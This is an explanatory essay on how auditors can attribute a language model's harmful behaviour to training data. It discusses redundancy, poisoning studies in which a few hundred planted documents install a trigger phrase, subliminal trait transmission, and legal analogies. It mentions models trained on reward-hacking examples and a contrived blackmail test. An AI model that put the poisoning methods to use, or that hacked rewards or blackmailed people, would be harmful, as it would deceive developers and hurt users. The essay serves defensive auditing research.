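Pretraining is a special case because nearly everything a language model does depends on it, including dangerous advice learned entirely from fine-tuning. Without pretraining, the model could hardly write a sentence. Similarly, deleting the whole training set always ends the behaviour, however redundant the data are, because an untrained model gives no advice. Since this is true for every output of every model, it doesn't help a developer decide which documents to remove.

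## What an audit can say about where a harmful behaviour came from

A developer, a regulator or a court may want an auditor to say which data caused a model's harmful behaviour. When the training data is redundant, "this dataset caused it" is too vague to test. Each of the ten harmful documents was in the training data, and each belongs to a group of three that would have been enough, but removing any one of them would not have prevented the behaviour. An auditor therefore has to say which of these claims the evidence supports.

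### Five claims about a source

| Claim | Evidence required | Effect of redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The source was in the training data | A search of the final training set, or reliable records of it | The claim is still testable, but copies make it hard to show whose version the model used |
| The source would have been enough | The behaviour appears after training without the other suspect sources, and disappears if this source goes too | Many sources can pass |
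| The behaviour needed the source | Training without this source alone ends or weakens the behaviour | Often no source passes |
| The source belongs to a group that was enough, or to one that the behaviour needed | The group has this effect, and loses it when the source leaves the group | Many sources pass, through many different groups |
| The source bears a given share | Results for many combinations of sources, and a rule for dividing the effect | The share depends on the rule and on the number of substitutes |

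An auditor can establish only the first claim without training any models. The other four are about what training would have produced with different data, and attribution scores can only suggest which sources to test.

Two training runs can prove that a document belongs to a group that was enough to produce the behaviour. Suppose an auditor trains a model on the harmless data and two of the ten harmful documents, and the behaviour doesn't appear until the auditor adds a third. The third document then belongs to such a group, so it passes the NESS test. If adding documents never stops the behaviour, the third document also belongs to a minimal deletion set, because deleting everything that the smaller run left out would end the behaviour, and putting back this one document would restore it. The hard part is finding a training set that is exactly one document short.

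### How many documents are enough in practice

The threshold of three documents is invented, but real models can have thresholds too. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch on data that included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. These documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the researchers trained three with each combination of settings.

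"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" reports that 100 poisoned documents failed to produce the planted behaviour. With 250, the behaviour appeared at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. A source's share of the training data is therefore a poor guide to whether it was enough to cause the behaviour.

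Suppose a training set contains 500 interchangeable documents that teach a harmful behaviour, and that deleting 250 of them would leave the behaviour in place while deleting 400 would end it. The smallest deletion that works is then between 251 and 400 documents. If two suppliers provided 250 each, either supplier's documents would have been enough to produce the behaviour. If five suppliers provided 100 each, no single supplier's documents would have been enough or necessary, so an audit that tested the suppliers one at a time would clear all five.

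Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, limits the finding to simple planted behaviours with low stakes. 250 documents may not be enough to teach a general willingness to deceive. The number needed may also depend on later training. When Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch languages after a phrase and then continued training it on clean text, the behaviour slowly weakened.

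### Four kinds of training run

Suppose one supplier provided dataset A and another provided dataset B. Both datasets contain harmful examples, and a model trained on both gives harmful answers to 40% of test questions. An auditor trains new models with both datasets, with only A, with only B and with neither, keeping the rest of the training data the same. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers from each kind of run for five possible patterns.

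| A and B | Only A | Only B | Neither | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | Either dataset was enough, and the behaviour needed at least one of them. |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | A was enough and the behaviour needed it. B made no difference, with or without A. |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The behaviour needed both datasets, and neither was enough. |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 | Each dataset added 20 points, whether or not the other was present. |
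| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | Neither dataset was necessary, because the rest of the data or the starting model was enough. |

If all four results are 40, either A or B might still have been enough to teach the behaviour if the rest of the data had been harmless. Testing this requires finding and removing whatever else teaches it.

Real results are noisier, so the auditor repeats each kind of run with different random seeds. Suppose ten runs of each kind give averages of 40%, 39%, 38% and 2%, in the order of the table, with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. The margin of error for the difference between two averages is then about 4.5 points. Leaving out A lowers the rate from 40% to 38%, a drop too small to distinguish from zero. This doesn't show that A has no effect, but the auditor can report that either dataset was enough for most of the behaviour, and that leaving out A alone lowers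 the rate by no more than about 6.5 points.

The auditor should also check that the suspect datasets have overlapping effects. Adding A to the rest of the data raises the rate by 37 points and adding B raises it by 36, but adding both raises it by only 38. That is 35 points less than the sum of the separate increases, a gap far larger than the noise and good evidence of redundancy.

These results don't establish each supplier's share. Each dataset has a Shapley value of 20 points in three of the five patterns, so the auditor can report that value only as the result of a chosen rule.

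The four results also don't show which dataset taught the original model the behaviour. If the developer trained the model on one dataset before the other and kept a checkpoint from in between, testing that checkpoint would show which one did.

### When harmless data matter

Whether a dataset was enough to produce a behaviour always depends on the rest of the training data. For example, in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, all for prompts that included the name Michael. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German.

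The researchers then added 100,000 clean number lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The fine-tuned model answered 72% of questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, and none if it didn't. Longer training didn't explain the change, because the same number of steps on the original 5,000 lists had no effect. Training on twenty times as many German-instructed lists, without the clean ones, produced at most 4% German answers. In a related test with 30,000 examples, training on clean lists alone produced no German answers.

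Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression model. In the original 5,000 lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so training can link German to the task instead of the name. The clean lists show the same task without the German influence, so the name best explains the difference.

An auditor who fine-tuned a model on the 5,000 lists alone would see no harmful behaviour and wrongly conclude that the lists were harmless. An auditor who treated the clean lists as dataset B would find that the behaviour needed both datasets, and the Shapley value would give the clean lists half the credit. But if the auditor kept the clean lists in every run, as part of the rest of the data, the German-instructed lists would be both sufficient and necessary. All these results are correct, so the report has to specify which data stayed in every run.

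Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on graded tasks, with an instruction to care only about passing the grader. After this training, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, about as often as before fine-tuning. When clean examples replaced 80% of the data, the rate rose to 15.7%. A developer who tests a new dataset by itself could therefore miss harmful behaviour that appears only when the model is trained on the full mixture.

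### Traits without obvious examples

The German number lists also show that a dataset can pass on a trait that nobody would find by reading the data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* calls this subliminal learning. A "teacher" model that favours owls, or is broadly misaligned, writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on these lists acquires the same trait. Anthropic notes that this happens only if the two models share a base model.

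Developers often train models on other models' answers, a practice called distillation, so inherited traits are a practical problem. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three traits in a version of Google's Gemini: negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. They report that filtering the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. This may be because mild examples of a trait remain after the obvious ones are removed, or because of subliminal learning.

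In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried to trace such traits. They note that asking a language model to judge each document can work well when the behaviour is obvious from the text, but tracing is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across a dataset. They therefore used an artificial case with both a poisoned dataset and a clean one. Their method, GradDiff, could identify the trait in the poisoned data without being given a description of it.

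Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that the teacher favoured Ronald Reagan, Stalin, Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and answered ordinary prompts. GradDiff's labels for the four cases were US politics, Soviet history, devotional language and British spelling. These labels are good clues about what a dataset teaches, but they don't show that any particular answer was needed to teach it.

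The teacher's whole set of answers is often the natural source to name for an inherited trait. An auditor can test this by replacing them all with another teacher's answers and training again. If the trait disappears, the auditor can attribute it to the choice of teacher without finding any answer that shows it.

### Scoring data against a concept

Ordinary attribution starts from one or a few outputs, which tends to favour documents with similar wording. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) start from a concept inside the model, such as "evil", and represent it by a direction v in the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while reading a text. They measure the concept's strength in a test text x as v · a(x), where a(x) are the activations for x. An influence function then estimates how each training example affects that strength, rather than the probability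 of a particular answer.

Tests of Concept Influence used models with seven and eight billion parameters, fine-tuned on mixtures of harmless examples and harmful ones such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the unwanted trait. In the tests of "evil" on the seven-billion-parameter model, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Because the tests removed examples in groups, they support the claim that the behaviour depended on the group, but they don't show that it needed each example.

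This approach suits traits a model learns from many unrelated documents, because it can find documents that share no topic or wording. But it doesn't solve the problem with copies, because it changes only the target in the influence formula and keeps the gradient and Hessian that make each copy's score small.

Vector Filter, a faster version of Concept Influence, measures how strongly the model's activations for each training example point in the concept's direction. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. But it measures whether a text expresses the concept, and a model may already produce similar text without having trained on it. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that this can make Vector Filter less informative about the effects of fine-tuning. An auditor can use it to help choose which documents to remove in the next experiment, but still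 needs to run that experiment.

### Deleting examples and rewriting them

The obvious way to test a list of suspect examples is to delete them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares deletion with changing what the examples teach. The researchers studied whether language models decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. For each of four models, they used influence functions to choose the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that seemed to strengthen this habit most and the 2.5% that seemed to weaken it most.

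Deleting these examples, or doubling their weight, had unstable effects and sometimes moved the habit in the wrong direction. Keeping the questions and rewriting the answers worked much better. Rewriting the answers as refusals made the model decline more often, and rewriting them as direct responses made it decline less. Rewriting the selected examples also had a larger effect than rewriting random ones, so the influence scores were useful for choosing which examples to change.

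The ridge example shows why redundancy could produce this result. With ten copies of an example whose correct answer is 1, the model's output is 10/11, or about 0.909. Deleting three copies lowers it only to 7/8, or 0.875, because the remaining seven still have the same answer. Rewriting three copies so that their answer is 0 lowers it to 7/11, or about 0.636, which is eight times as large a drop, because the rewritten copies pull the output towards 0. If the output is harmful whenever it is at least 0.7, the developer would have to delete eight copies to prevent the harm, but rewrite only three.

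Rewriting a training document is a good way to change a redundant behaviour but gives weaker evidence of where the behaviour came from. Deleting a document tests what would have happened without it, while rewriting it tests what would have happened if it had taught the opposite. A document that had no effect in the original run could still have a large effect once rewritten, so a successful rewrite doesn't show that the original document caused the behaviour.

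Engels and Nanda found a similar contrast with inherited traits. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the original teacher's answers with a different teacher's removed the blackmail and the confusion about dates, but dropping the prompts did not. Redundancy is a plausible explanation, because the original teacher's other answers could still pass on the traits. The new teacher's answers may also have taught something that suppressed the traits.

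Barlark reports that *GhostBusters* also found replacement generally better than deletion. When a new method, SwapMagic, chose 1% of the poisoned documents to replace with clean versions, the rate at which a student mentioned the favoured subject fell from 63% to 31%. It fell to 37% when MAGIC chose the documents, 54% when a language model did, and 61% when the choice was random. According to the summary, though, the researchers considered their test unrealistically easy and had negative preliminary results in more realistic settings. There is still little evidence that an auditor could do this with an ordinary commercial model.

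### "Our data made no difference"

If either of two suppliers' datasets was enough on its own to produce a harmful behaviour, each supplier can correctly say that the behaviour would have been the same without its data. It doesn't follow that the behaviour would have been the same without both datasets.

A supplier can strengthen this defence by copying or splitting its data, or by choosing a convenient attribution method. An auditor should therefore fix the sources, how the behaviour is measured and the attribution methods before seeing any results.

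When several authors each argue that their own document made no difference, a good response is for the auditor to train a model without any of those documents. If the behaviour ends, the documents together did make a difference. If it continues, some other part of the data was also enough to cause it, and the auditor has to widen the search.

Joint removal can also implicate a harmless document. The owner of the cake recipe could truthfully make the same defence, and a model trained without the recipe and the ten harmful documents would no longer show the behaviour. To tell the recipe from the harmful documents, the auditor can add each one separately to a training set that is one harmful document short of producing the behaviour. Only adding a harmful document would then produce it.

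An accuser can also exploit redundancy. If datasets A and B would each have been enough to produce the behaviour, someone who wants to blame supplier A can truthfully report that A would have been enough and leave out B. To compare the sources fairly, the auditor should report whether each suspect source was sufficient and whether it was necessary, along with the result of removing them all together.

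### How courts have handled similar harms

Courts don't always accept the defence that the harm would have happened anyway. In *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway* (1927), a fire started by a locomotive merged with another of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have burned it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held the railway liable for the entire loss. This is the closest legal parallel to datasets A and B, but courts hold each wrongdoer fully liable to decide who should compensate the victim. It doesn't mean each fire did all the damage by itself.

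*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women and that later caused cancer in some of their daughters. About 200 companies had made it, and the plaintiff couldn't identify the maker of the pills her mother took. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it hadn't made those pills.

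In *Sindell*, some company had made the pills that the mother took, but nobody could tell which. In the case of A and B, even complete information about the data would not single out one dataset, because both were enough. *Sindell* is a better guide when an auditor knows that one of several suppliers provided a harmful page but has lost the record of which one.

Dividing responsibility by market share also works better for drugs than for documents. The companies sold the same drug, so over many lawsuits a company with 10% of the market would pay for roughly the harm its pills had caused. That reasoning doesn't apply to shares of the training text, as the 250 planted documents show.

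*Paroline v. United States* (2014) is closer to the case of many small contributors. A man had pleaded guilty to possessing images of child sexual abuse, including two of a victim who sought nearly $3.4 million in restitution for losses connected with the continuing circulation of her images. Thousands of other people had viewed them, so nobody could show that her losses would have been smaller without this one offender.

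The US Supreme Court ruled that the offender should pay for part of the harm, but not all of it. It told lower courts to set a reasonable amount that reflected his relative role, considering factors such as the number of other offenders and whether he had distributed the images, but it gave no exact formula. Its approach supports the idea that someone can owe a share even if the harm didn't depend on that person alone.

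The analogy has limits. Everyone who possessed the images had committed a crime, but the author of a harmful training document may never have agreed to its use. A court also has to set an amount, whereas an auditor can report only which combinations produce the behaviour, without assigning shares. Auditors can sometimes get evidence that courts can't, because a developer can train another model without one dataset, but nobody could repeat the victim's life without one offender.

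### Cost, access and disclosure

The audit of A and B needs 40 training runs if the auditor uses ten seeds for each combination. Testing every combination of ten suppliers would take 10,240 runs, which could be feasible for a small fine-tuning dataset but not for pretraining a large model. The auditor can reduce this to 22 combinations by testing only the full set, each supplier alone, the set without each supplier in turn, and the set without all ten. That would still miss groups such as the five suppliers with 100 documents each, because the relevant threshold lies between one supplier and all of them.

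Using smaller models also saves money. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that estimate, a 13-billion-parameter model in the study by Souly and colleagues needed about 470 times as much computation as a 600-million-parameter one with the standard amount of data for its size. Forty of the small runs would take less than a tenth of the computation of one large run. For the planted gibberish, the small models would also have led to the right conclusion about 100 and 250 documents. This may not hold for broader traits, because Kazdan and colleagues found that the same data can be more redundant for a stronger model.

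An outside auditor would need the final training data, records of where they came from, the training code and settings, and either the starting model or enough computation to train it. Claims about what happened in the original run also require checkpoints and the order of the data. For an auditor who has only the finished model, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose training it further to measure how sensitive it is to particular examples. This can show how the model responds to a document, but not whether the behaviour would have appeared without it.

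Current disclosure rules provide much less. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 (reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024) has required developers to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train generative AI systems available to the public in the state. Some systems are exempt, such as those built only for national security. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, any cleaning or processing, and the dates when the datasets were first used. The number of data points can be a general range.

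xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, is challenging the law, arguing that it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to temporarily block the law. According to an excerpt from the ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the judge reasoned that the disclosures help people decide whether to use a model or rely on what it produces. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that an appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28.

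A summary written for consumers can help with the first of the five claims, but only at the level of whole datasets. Popular AI notes that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works. OpenAI's disclosure, for example, groups its data into broad categories such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data. It doesn't let an author check whether a particular page was in the training set, or an auditor repeat the training without that page.

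An auditor could estimate from the dates of first use which dataset came first, but not the order of individual examples or what the model had learned by each date. The law also requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data. It doesn't expressly require them to name the model that generated the data, which an auditor would need to know to investigate an inherited trait.
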